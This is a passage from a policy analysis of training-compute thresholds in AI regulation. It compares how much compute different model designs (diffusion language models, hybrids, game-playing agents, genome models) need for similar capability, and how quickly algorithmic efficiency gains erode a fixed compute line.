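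People can also combine narrow and general systems. For example, a language model might run a biological design program for a user. SB 53 excludes harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to the harm. If the specialised program did nearly all the dangerous work, the language model's developer could invoke this exclusion, while the program's developer might not be subject to the law.

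A legislature could include narrow systems without burdening small developers by applying a high threshold to every kind of model, as New York's original wording did. That wording would have changed little in practice, since Epoch AI's mid-2025 review found only language and video models above even 10^25. To cover biological models, a law would need a much lower threshold for biology alone, like the one in President Biden's revoked executive order, and Heim and Koessler doubt that training compute is a useful sign of danger in such models.

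## Whether equal compute means equal capability

The three American state laws use one compute threshold for every foundation model, whatever its design, and the EU uses one systemic-risk threshold for every general-purpose model. A single figure makes sense only if equal training compute produces roughly the same capability or risk in different designs. Researchers have tested this for language models by training several designs with equal compute. Game-playing agents and genome models can't be compared with language models on the same tests, so for them one can only look at what similar amounts of compute have produced.

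### Diffusion and next-token language models

Most of these tests compare loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it wasn't trained on. Researchers fix a compute budget, train models of several sizes on it and record the lowest loss. They try several sizes because a model too large for the budget is trained on too little text, while one too small can't make full use of its training text. They repeat this at other budgets and draw a curve for each design. The curves show how much more compute one design needs to reach the same loss as another.

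Before building LLaDA, Nie, Zhu and colleagues trained diffusion models and next-token models on the same text, with budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP (*Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text*, 2024). As the budget grew, both designs improved at about the same rate, but the diffusion models needed about 16 times as much compute to reach the same loss. If that ratio held at larger scale, a diffusion model trained with 10^25 FLOP would only match a next-token model trained with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

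Loss is an imperfect measure of usefulness, though. A diffusion model with 1.1 billion parameters beat TinyLlama, a next-token model of the same size and training compute, on four of eight tests of common sense and reading. After fine-tuning on extra mathematics problems, it was competitive with Llama 2 7B on school mathematics, despite using less than 5 per cent of that model's pre-training compute.

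*Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison and again found a factor of 16, or about 14 with a less noisy version of the training objective. The latest and largest study, *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), is based on about 1,700 trained models. It found a lower factor for the designs that developers now use, and found that part of the gap came from the scoring.

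A next-token model computes the exact probability of a text one token at a time. Earlier studies scored diffusion models by averaging over random orders of filling in the blanks, which can only overstate the loss. In practice, these models usually fill in the token they are most confident about rather than a random one. When Wang and colleagues scored the same trained models in that order, the gap fell from 17.8 to 12.8.

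Nearly all large diffusion language models now generate text in blocks from left to right, using diffusion only inside each block.

| Diffusion design | Compute needed to match a next-token model |
|---|---|
| Whole text at once, older scoring | 17.8 times |
| Whole text at once, exact scoring | 12.8 times |
| Blocks of 32 tokens, one network | 9.6 times |
| Blocks of 32 tokens, two-part network | 7.8 times |
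| Blocks of 8 tokens, two-part network | 4.6 times |
| Blocks of 4 tokens, two-part network | 3.0 times |

In the two-part network, an encoder reads the finished text and a decoder fills in the current block. A single network has to process two copies of the text in training, one clean and one partly blanked out, which roughly doubles the operations per step. (A developer who applied the 6PD shortcut to the length of the original text would therefore report only about half the compute.)

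Smaller blocks also make a diffusion model more like an autoregressive model. With blocks of one token, it would predict the next token just as an autoregressive model does, so it isn't surprising that the gap between the two narrows as blocks shrink.

Wang and colleagues' main comparison stops at 10^20 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the EU threshold. At three times that budget, two of the diffusion designs were still behind by almost exactly the predicted margin. Extending the fitted curves to a diffusion run of 10^25 FLOP would shrink the factor of 12.8 to about 6, but Wang and colleagues trust their slopes only within the range they tested. They also used one random seed and the same learning rate and batch size throughout. At the three largest budgets, five of the designs ranked in the same order on eight standard tests as they did by loss, so designs with lower loss also gave better answers.

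In all these results, the diffusion model is weaker at equal compute. A developer who switched to diffusion to stay below a threshold would end up with a worse model. The threshold would instead err by covering some diffusion models that are less capable than the models it was meant for.

Scarce data can reverse this. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained both designs repeatedly on limited text. The next-token models were ahead at low compute but soon stopped improving. Earlier research had found that next-token models learn almost as much from four passes over a text as from the same amount of new text. Diffusion models benefited from far more repetition, probably because each pass hides different words and so gives the model something new to predict.

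With enough compute, the diffusion models overtook the others. The compute needed for this rose as a power law with the amount of distinct text. A developer with a very large collection of text would therefore need much more compute before diffusion did better. But a developer who had run out of new text might get a more capable model from 10^25 FLOP by using diffusion. In that case, it would be wrong to infer from the factor of 16 that diffusion achieves less with the same compute.

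Several companies have trained diffusion language models despite the extra compute required. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes Mercury, the first commercial diffusion language model, as well as Google's Gemma Diffusion and NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion, which has up to 35 billion parameters. LLaDA2.0, from Bie and colleagues, has 100 billion. The main attraction of these models is their speed. According to Wang and colleagues, developers of open models report that their models generate text about 2.5 times as fast as next-token models of comparable accuracy, and commercial developers claim up to 10 times.

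Google's choice also shows that training efficiency only loosely determines what companies build. Gemma Diffusion belongs to a type that replaces words with random ones instead of blanks. In Sahoo and colleagues' experiments, this type needed about 23 times as much compute as a next-token model to reach the same loss. Google's version also uses blocks and a two-part network, which those experiments may not reflect.

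Some diffusion models avoid most of the training compute by starting from a finished next-token model. *Rethinking the Generation Order of Block Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives two examples. SDAR 8B's developers trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on another 54 billion tokens, and Fast-dLLM v2's developers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on only about another billion. By the 6PD formula, these conversions took about 2.6 × 10^21 and 4 × 10^19 FLOP. A regulator who counted only the diffusion training would mistake Fast-dLLM v2 for a small experiment, even though most of its capability comes from the far larger run that produced Qwen.

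### State-space and hybrid models

Hybrids, which mix attention with layers that carry forward a fixed-size summary, do slightly better than transformers at equal compute. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares transformers, purely recurrent models and hybrids with 60 million to 760 million parameters. The researchers gave all three the same data and optimiser settings, and counted the operations for each. The hybrids needed less compute and less data than the transformers to reach a given loss.

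*Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) attributes the hybrids' advantage to combining the strengths of two kinds of layer. Attention layers can look up an earlier word exactly, which helps with copying a name or closing a bracket. Recurrent layers are better at tracking things that change over the course of a text, such as the position of the pieces in a written-out chess game. *Characterizing State Space Model and Hybrid Language Model Performance with Long Context* (2025) notes that models without any attention have been weaker at precise retrieval and at learning a complicated task from examples in the prompt. A pure state-space model could therefore have the same average loss as a transformer and still fail at particular tasks.

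A compute threshold set for transformers will allow hybrids slightly more capability. This hardly matters in practice, because developers already use hybrids such as Nemotron 3 as ordinary language models, and nothing in these experiments suggests that a hybrid could match a 10^25 FLOP transformer with a hundredth of the compute. However, the experiments are small, so they can't rule out that the hybrids' advantage grows with scale.

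The ranking can also change with the data. Arc Institute's *Evo* compares an improved transformer, Mamba and two convolutional designs, one of them with some attention, trained on DNA one letter at a time. Across more than 300 models, with between 6 million and a billion parameters, transformers improved more slowly with compute than the alternatives. A regulator who worked out a conversion factor between two architectures on English text couldn't assume that it held for DNA.

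### Game-playing agents

A system that learns a single task can become superhuman with very little compute. AlphaGo Zero's shorter run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. Its network had about half as many layers as the one in the 40-day run, so under the same assumptions its self-play took about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The resulting program won all 100 of its games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero's training compute in this run was a 400th of the EU threshold and about a fifth of the total for LLaDA 8B, a fairly modest language model.

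This is weak evidence about dangerous systems, because Go suits this kind of learning unusually well. A computer can simulate the game perfectly with very little computation and can always determine who won. Nobody can simulate a company or a laboratory that accurately, let alone millions of times. Some computer security tasks are more like Go, since a program can often check whether an attack on a test system succeeded. If an agent could learn to attack real systems that way, it might become dangerous with far less compute than any existing threshold. If it could do nothing else, neither the EU's rules for general-purpose models nor California's SB 53 would cover it.

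### Biological models

The genome model Evo 2 allows a closer comparison, because its training run was about as large as those of some well-known language models. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe it in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. They trained it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA to predict the next letter. The network has 40.3 billion parameters and combines three kinds of convolution with attention, so it isn't a standard transformer. They put its training compute at 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP. This is the 6PD figure, which leaves out the extra computation needed for long sequences, here up to a million letters.

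The Chinese language model DeepSeek-V3 is listed at 3.28 × 10^24 FLOP, only about 50 per cent more than the DNA model Evo 2. DeepSeek-V3 can write software and discuss history. Evo 2 can do neither, but it can predict whether a mutation in a gene linked to breast cancer is likely to be harmful, and it can write DNA sequences as long as a small bacterial genome. Neither can meaningfully be called the more capable model, so equal compute can't mean equal capability here.

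Compute may still track capability within biology. Evo 2 was trained with about 180 times as much compute as Evo 1. When Brixi and colleagues used both models to generate bacterial DNA, nearly 70 per cent of Evo 2's genes resembled known protein families, compared with 18 per cent of Evo 1's. But the data and architecture had also changed, so the improvement can't be attributed to compute alone.

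The choice of training data clearly affected risk. As a precaution, Brixi and colleagues left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. The model was poor at predicting such sequences, and when testers tried to make it produce proteins of human viruses, the results were effectively random. A model trained on the same number of letters with those viruses included would have used the same compute but would presumably have been more dangerous. Brixi and colleagues warn that further training for a specific task might undo the protection.

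AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs presented in 2024, applies diffusion to biology. It starts with random positions for the atoms of a protein and the molecules around it, then removes the noise until a structure remains. It works on the same principle as image generators but with different data and for a different purpose, so the 16-fold gap measured on text cannot be used to judge AlphaFold 3.

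### The biological line of 10^23

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 is the main example of a separate compute threshold for one domain. Its reporting threshold for models trained primarily on biological sequence data was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one. The order didn't explain either number. The difference probably reflects how much smaller biological models are. In Brixi and colleagues' list, the protein models ESM 3 and xTrimo took 1.07 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The general threshold of 10^26 would have missed both, as well as Evo 2, which fell below it by a factor of 44. The officials who wrote the order may also have thought that a given level of skill is more dangerous in biology than in most fields.

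The two main versions of Evo 2 fall on either side of the lower line. The smaller one has 6.5 billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion letters of DNA, which gives about 9.4 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the line. The larger one's training compute was 22 times the line. The larger version did better on some tests, but Brixi and colleagues published both openly and excluded the same viruses from the training data of both. Nothing they report suggests that the larger version poses a new kind of danger.

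The wording was another weakness. AlphaFold 3 learned largely from measured three-dimensional structures, so its developers could have argued that they hadn't trained it primarily on sequences.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any developer could have reported Evo 2 under it. The three state laws passed since then have no lower threshold for biology. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a control at a later stage, requiring federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. This works regardless of which model designed a sequence or how much compute the model took. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty instead sets low compute limits. If its cap of 10^24 FLOP applied to every kind of model, it would have ruled out Evo 2 and, by a small margin, ESM 3.

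### Byrnes's argument about a new kind of algorithm

All the language and genome models above are neural networks that learn by predicting missing or upcoming parts of a large dataset. Hooker expects better architectures to break the link between compute and performance. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, went much further in 2025, arguing that language models will never become superintelligent and that a different kind of algorithm will, with very little hardware.

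Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. People found companies and invent new sciences without anyone redesigning their brains for the purpose, so there must be a learning algorithm that can do such things. He thinks it must also be fairly simple, because about 25,000 genes specify the brain and the rest of the body. Researchers haven't found this algorithm yet, but he expects them to reach superintelligence within about two years of having a version that does anything impressive, and perhaps almost immediately.

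Byrnes guesses, based on his views about what the brain computes, that one gaming graphics card could train and run a human-level system. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the compute developers used for language models in 2022. His reference is GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so his estimate comes to around 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

If Byrnes is right, the training run would not trigger any current law. At 2 × 10^22 operations, it would be 500 times below the EU's 10^25 threshold and below even the 10^23 line. Byrnes expects researchers to use something like ten H100s in practice, which would finish the run in about 11 weeks at 30 per cent of their peak speed. The draft treaty would require approval for a run of that size, but it allows up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, so inspectors might never learn of it. Byrnes estimates that tens of thousands of groups around the world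 could do the training, and he is pessimistic about regulating it at all.

The hardware estimate is the least secure part of the argument. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between its cells. A program with a one-byte parameter for each connection would need 100 terabytes of memory, more than a hundred times what ten H100s have. Byrnes's estimate therefore holds only if the algorithm needs far fewer parameters. He also says nobody knows when such an algorithm will arrive, but suggests 5 to 25 years.

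One reply is that past improvements in architecture helped mainly at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the transformer's advantage over an older recurrent design grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the target loss fell. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that a hard cap on training runs would work better than earlier estimates implied. Researchers limited to small runs would gain less from a new design and find it harder to tell whether it beats a well-tuned old one.

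Byrnes accepts this account of the transformer, but in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) he argues that the algorithm he expects wouldn't depend on huge amounts of training data, and that researchers could test and improve it much faster than a language model because each run would take little compute.

The historical record can't settle this, because AI companies were buying more chips every year and so adopted designs that made good use of them. A design that worked well only on a small computer would have attracted less attention. Forethought also concedes that future algorithms may differ greatly from past ones. Still, Byrnes has no working example. In the equal-compute experiments on language models, the hybrids were only somewhat more efficient than transformers, and a general system that needed a thousandth of the compute would be far outside the range of those results.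 His scenario is a good reason not to rely on compute limits alone, but it doesn't help a regulator choose a number, because a limit low enough to cover ten H100s would also cover a great deal of ordinary research.

### Separate lines by domain

A regulator could correct for design by setting a separate compute line for each type of model. The results for diffusion language models are a reason against this, because the right adjustment varies widely. A model that fills in a whole text at once would need a line about 13 times higher than a next-token model, but with blocks of four tokens the factor would be only 3, and with scarce data it might drop below 1. Developers would also have a reason to choose whichever label brought the higher line. NVIDIA trains its Nemotron Diffusion models both to predict the next token and to fill in blanks, so it could claim either label. One line for all language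 models avoids these disputes. The drawback is that some weak diffusion models would have to meet duties meant for stronger ones, which is tolerable under a threshold but more serious under a cap.

Hybrid models produce the same kind of output as transformers, and their efficiency differs too little to require a separate compute cap. A lower cap for game-playing agents would cover programs that are superhuman at something harmless.

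Biology has the best case for a separate compute threshold. The largest biological run in Brixi and colleagues' list used a sixteenth as much compute as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, so a threshold set for leading language models will miss the leading biological models for as long as that gap lasts. Genome models are also fairly easy to distinguish from chatbots. But excluding viruses from Evo 2's training data made a difference that no compute figure would show. A threshold of 10^23 operations would be more useful if developers who crossed it had to disclose what the model was trained on, including whether the data contained viruses that infect humans.

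## How fast efficiency gains erode a fixed line

Whatever figure a legislature chooses, developers will later need less compute to reach the capability it had in mind. If a capability takes C₀ operations today and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it takes

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

A tenfold fall therefore takes ln 10 / ln g years. Most published estimates of g for language models lie between 3 and 60, the range Barnett gives. The table applies four of these estimates to a capability that initially takes 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the three American states.

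| g | Time to fall to 10^25 FLOP | Time to fall to 10^24 FLOP | Compute needed after two years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 months | 50 months | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6 | 15 months | 31 months | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 16 | 10 months | 20 months | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| 60 | 7 months | 13 months | 2.8 × 10^22 |

The rate of efficiency gains also determines how long small clusters stay harmless. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would let clusters of up to 16 H100 chips operate outside monitored facilities. At 30 per cent of their peak speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.5 × 10^23 operations in a year. A capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would be achievable on such a cluster in nearly four years at g = 3, but in about a year at g = 60.

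The formula assumes that g is the same every year and at every scale, so that a training run of 10^22 FLOP benefits as much as one of 10^26. It also assumes that every developer has the best methods, although companies keep many of theirs secret. And it counts only training compute, so a model that matches an older one by using more compute on each question appears more efficient than it is. All of these assumptions are doubtful, and estimates of g differ partly because researchers handle them differently.

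### How researchers measure g

The figure of about 3 comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who compared hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They estimated that the compute needed to predict text equally well had halved every eight months, which makes g about 2.8. In total, they credited better algorithms with a 22,000-fold saving. (Spread evenly over eleven years, that would be only 2.5 a year.)

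Their estimate covers only pre-training and leaves out any later gains from reinforcement learning. It may also be too high even for pre-training. Compute budgets grew while algorithms improved, so a statistical fit can easily mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this might cut the total saving by about a factor of ten, which would bring g down to about 2.

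The figure of 6 comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who measured capability by test results instead. A single benchmark is little use for this, because models soon get nearly everything right and the scores stop rising. They therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and fitted

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model scores 50 per cent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its own capability. On the resulting scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

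They then related capability to training compute F:

C = k · ln F + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they needed models that differed in compute but shared a recipe, and they had enough data for only three families, all versions of Meta's Llama. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives

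g = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, small differences in k change the estimated rate a lot. The two older Llama families give rates of 5 and 4, while Llama 3.1, with a k of 0.12, gives about 20. Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it, and their full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. The estimate depends too heavily on three families of four models each for a legislature to know from it whether it has one year or several.

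The higher figure also reflects a difference in what the two studies measured. Benchmark scores improve when a developer trains a model to reason, even if the model gets no better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released in November 2026, provides evidence of this by reporting the pre-training loss of the company's models on a fixed set of text. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it has since fallen below 0.8. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the published series shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pre-training, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. The loss has improved quickly again from GPT-5.3 onwards.

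These losses aren't enough to calculate g without knowing how much compute each model took. GPT-5.2 might have matched GPT-4's loss with the same compute or with a tenth of it.

### Reaching a capability and copying it

The figures of 16 and 60 describe how quickly later developers reduce the training compute needed to reproduce an existing capability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses Epoch AI's compute estimates and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. For each level of the index, the author picked out the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less training compute than any model before them, and fitted a line through them. The median line fell 16-fold a year. A weighted average fell about 60-fold, but the author chose the weights subjectively. For the following year he expected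 a fall of about 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that it would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

Copying a capability should be faster than discovering it. A later developer knows that the goal is achievable, can often read how others approached it, and can train on the stronger model's answers. A model trained on those answers benefits from some of the compute spent on the stronger model, but its own total doesn't include that compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models out for this reason. When they tracked the most compute-efficient models instead of the most capable ones, their estimate of the efficiency gain rose from a factor of 6 to a factor of 9 a year.

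Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, one of their co-authors, agreed in a discussion of the MIRI estimate that a factor of 3 a year is too low for catching up. But a factor of 60 is probably too high. Newer models may do well partly because their developers tuned them to the benchmarks, or because test questions had leaked into their training data. The trend is also measured from the first model to reach a given level, and if that model was trained inefficiently, the later fall in compute looks steeper.

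Newer models also reason at length, which moves some of the compute from training to use. Whether this shift should count as an efficiency gain depends on the purpose of the estimate. It does count for a limit on training compute, because the developer gets the capability while reporting less compute.

GPT-4 provides a rough check on the highest rates. OpenAI released it in March 2023, and a common estimate of its training compute is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If g had been 60 ever since, a developer in December 2026 could have trained an equally good model with about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, or four hours on a single H100 at 30 per cent of its peak speed. Even at g = 16, it would take one chip less than a month. No one is known to have trained a GPT-4-class model from scratch with so little compute, so a rate of 60 can't have held for that long at that level of capability. Perhaps the compute required falls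 steeply just after a capability first appears, while developers remove the obvious waste, and more slowly afterwards. If so, the highest rates would be reasonable estimates for the first year but too high by the fourth.

The rate for leading models indicates how soon a new and possibly dangerous capability could first appear below a threshold. The catch-up rate indicates how long a regulator then has before many developers can reproduce that capability without crossing the threshold.

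The 16-fold rate probably overstates how fast a cap at 10^24 FLOP would erode. Developers caught up quickly between 2023 and 2025 partly because larger models kept appearing for them to learn from. If no one could train above the cap, developers could still learn from the models that existed when it began, but no stronger ones would replace them.

### Gains that depend on scale

Most estimates apply one value of g to training runs of all sizes. Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by trying to trace the 22,000-fold saving to individual improvements. They removed one improvement at a time from a small modern transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements each saved less than half the compute.

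The savings also overlapped. The separate results multiply to a 21.7-fold efficiency gain for the modern transformer over an LSTM, the older recurrent design it replaced, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Including published estimates for mixture-of-experts layers, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens raised the total to about 76-fold, which left a 290-fold gap unexplained.

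Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gap to two changes that save more as training runs grow. The first is the move from LSTMs to transformers, and the second is a better rule for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more text. An influential rule from 2020 put too much of each budget increase into the model. A 2022 correction, known as Chinchilla scaling, increases model size and text in equal proportion. The 2020 rule wasted little compute in small runs, but the waste grew with the size of the run.

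They extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

352 (transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

Efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.1 a year from 2012 to 2023. Two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

The calculation extrapolates a long way from small experiments. The largest transformer tested had 29 million parameters, and the fitted curves start at 10^16 FLOP, about a millionth of the budget they are extended to. The result is also sensitive to the slope of the LSTM's curve, and few researchers have tried to find the best settings for a large LSTM. Better tuning of the LSTM would reduce the transformer's apparent advantage. The experiments also exclude developments since 2023, including the recent gains from reinforcement learning.

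If the main finding holds, g depends on where the limit is. Over a decade, the total saving was less than 100-fold for developers at 10^15 FLOP but thousands-fold for those at 10^22. A limit of 10^26 would then erode faster than one of 10^22. A cap would also slow its own erosion by keeping training runs small, whereas a threshold leaves developers free to keep scaling.

The results also make it risky to project past rates forward. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, all of the same design. Their efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year, only because the models get larger, while their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. The first figure is of little use to a regulator concerned with today's transformers, because developers have already switched from LSTMs and only another change of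 that kind would repeat the gain.

Some evidence suggests instead that progress is speeding up. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the capability of leading models rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Their figure combines better algorithms with more compute, so it doesn't show that g doubled. AI systems may also be starting to speed up the search for better algorithms. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity and quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks that gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. If so, a rate estimated from pre-2024 data will be too low.

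### Images, video and reinforcement learning

For systems other than language models, researchers have measured the rate properly only for image classifiers, which name the object in a picture. Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 classifier, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Erdil and Besiroglu later found a faster rate. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* gives their central estimate as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or a g of about 2.5, with an 80 per cent interval from 1.8 to 6.0.

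No one appears to have measured a yearly rate of efficiency gains for image or video generators. Hernandez and Brown reported faster gains for some reinforcement learning systems, but these were individual comparisons, and no one seems to have estimated a general rate for game-playing agents or for the reinforcement learning of language models. A classifier's rate is a poor substitute for a generator's, since choosing from a fixed list of labels is a very different task from generating a convincing video. To estimate a rate for video, researchers would need each model's training compute and its results on a standard test used for both old and new models, and neither is available for Sora or Veo.

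Training Meta's Movie Gen took slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. If video generators gain efficiency as fast as image classifiers did, a later developer could match it with 10^24 FLOP after about 30 months. At the central estimate of the rate for language models, it would take 15 months.

| Estimate | What stays fixed | Years of data | g | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Text prediction, rebuilt from experiments | 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 37 months |
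| Erdil and Besiroglu | Accuracy in classifying images | 2012–2022 | 2.5 | 30 months |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Text prediction | 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 27 months |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, most capable models | Combined benchmark score | To 2025 | 6 (1 to 50) | 15 months |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, most efficient models | Combined benchmark score | To 2025 | 9 (3 to 40) | 13 months |
| MIRI, median | Combined benchmark score, copies included | 2023–2025 | 16 | 10 months |
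| MIRI, weighted average | Combined benchmark score, copies included | 2023–2025 | 60 | 7 months |

### Leading models with less compute

Until 2025, each main version of GPT took far more training compute than the one before, roughly 100 times more for each whole version number. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely broke this pattern by using less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5 did, although it outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

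Epoch AI's explanation is reinforcement learning. Around September 2024, developers found ways of training models to reason that could cut pre-training by roughly nine-tenths with no loss of performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer could get the same result by spending $20 million on pre-training instead of $200 million, with spending on the later stages unchanged at $2 million. OpenAI applied the new methods to a smaller model because using them at GPT-4.5's scale would have taken more time and experiments, and competitors were close behind.

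On the benchmark scale, GPT-4.5 has a capability of 2.09, which is 0.56 below GPT-5 in its long-reasoning setting. With the average k of 0.168, OpenAI would have needed about 28 times as much compute to close that gap by enlarging GPT-4.5 alone. The two releases were about six months apart, so even a sixfold yearly efficiency gain would have predicted a saving of only about 2.4-fold. Some of the difference comes from exchanging training compute for compute used to answer questions, since GPT-5 uses more of the latter than GPT-4.5 on hard questions. Still, a smooth curve can fit a single step badly, and a legislature that had planned for a steady decline in the compute needed would have been wrong within months.

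*Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal paper hosted by the law firm Cravath, warns that definitions based on FLOP may not be sustainable because new architectures are making training more efficient. The evidence from GPT-5 fits the warning about definitions, but OpenAI made its saving without relying on a new architecture, by changing how it trained the model after pre-training.

In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. He said that most of the Claude models released that year, including ones that advanced the frontier, had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP in a single training run, and many far less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported the post in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

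McCandlish gave no total for any model and didn't explain how he counted. If "a single training run" means pre-training only, a model could still exceed 10^26 under the Californian rule, which adds fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The EU's cumulative total would also include the compute used to generate private synthetic data. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published the same day, plots Anthropic's pre-training loss over time, but the curve doesn't show how much compute went into each point.

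No outsider has publicly checked the claim. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, saw internal data on training compute while preparing *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The assessment was about how far AI speeds up AI research, and it came out a month before McCandlish's post.

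If McCandlish is right, and his figure includes all the training that counts under the law, most of the year's Claude models were below the 10^26 threshold in California, New York and Illinois. One model above 10^26 is enough to make a company a frontier developer in California, so Anthropic might still have general duties there. But the duty to publish information about each new frontier model wouldn't apply to the models below the threshold, however capable they were. Many of them could still be above the EU's threshold of 10^25, because a figure "far less" than 10^26 can still exceed 10^25.

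Epoch AI notes that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 were trained with less than three times as much compute as GPT-4. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than that and didn't clearly beat the best models from rival companies. Both cases weaken one argument for compute thresholds, which is that new dangers will appear first in the models with the most training compute because those have always been the best.

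### Whether the largest developers stay ahead

The usual reply is that efficiency helps everyone, including the companies with the most chips. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two consequences of the same improvement. Through the "access effect", more developers can afford a given level of performance. Through the "performance effect", each developer gets more performance for the same money. A company that can spend 100 times as much as its rivals still gets a better model than they do, so it should be the first to discover a new capability, dangerous or otherwise. (Heim also co-wrote the main defence of compute thresholds as a first filter, so the two arguments aren't independent.)

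On this account, a threshold can keep working even as old capabilities spread below it. Regulators would learn about each new danger from the largest developers and could prepare before others caught up. Pilz and colleagues say only that supervising large developers addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time", because dangerous capabilities eventually spread.

Efficiency gains may erode a fixed compute line quickly. In *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, Epoch AI expects anything that leading models can do to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. Money is also unlikely to hold small developers back for long, since hardware gets cheaper while algorithms improve. Pilz and colleagues cite evidence that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, a run of 10^26 FLOP cost about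 $70 million. If algorithmic efficiency also triples every year (g = 3), the same capability would cost less than $1 million three years later. With g = 6, it would cost about $115,000.

The lead also shrinks where there is little left to improve. Pilz and colleagues give the example of handwritten digit recognition, where programs have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s. Image generation may be approaching a similar ceiling for ordinary uses. Once pictures look real and match their descriptions, a company with 100 times the compute gains little from the extra, and small developers can catch up.

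The argument that a fixed compute threshold will still catch the largest developers assumes that they turn efficiency savings into larger final training runs. GPT-5 and the Claude models fit poorly with that assumption. Developers may use the chips for experiments instead. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, even as its flagship model took less compute to train. The company with the most compute can therefore stay ahead while its best model falls below the threshold. A threshold based on the final run would then miss the leader as well as its followers.

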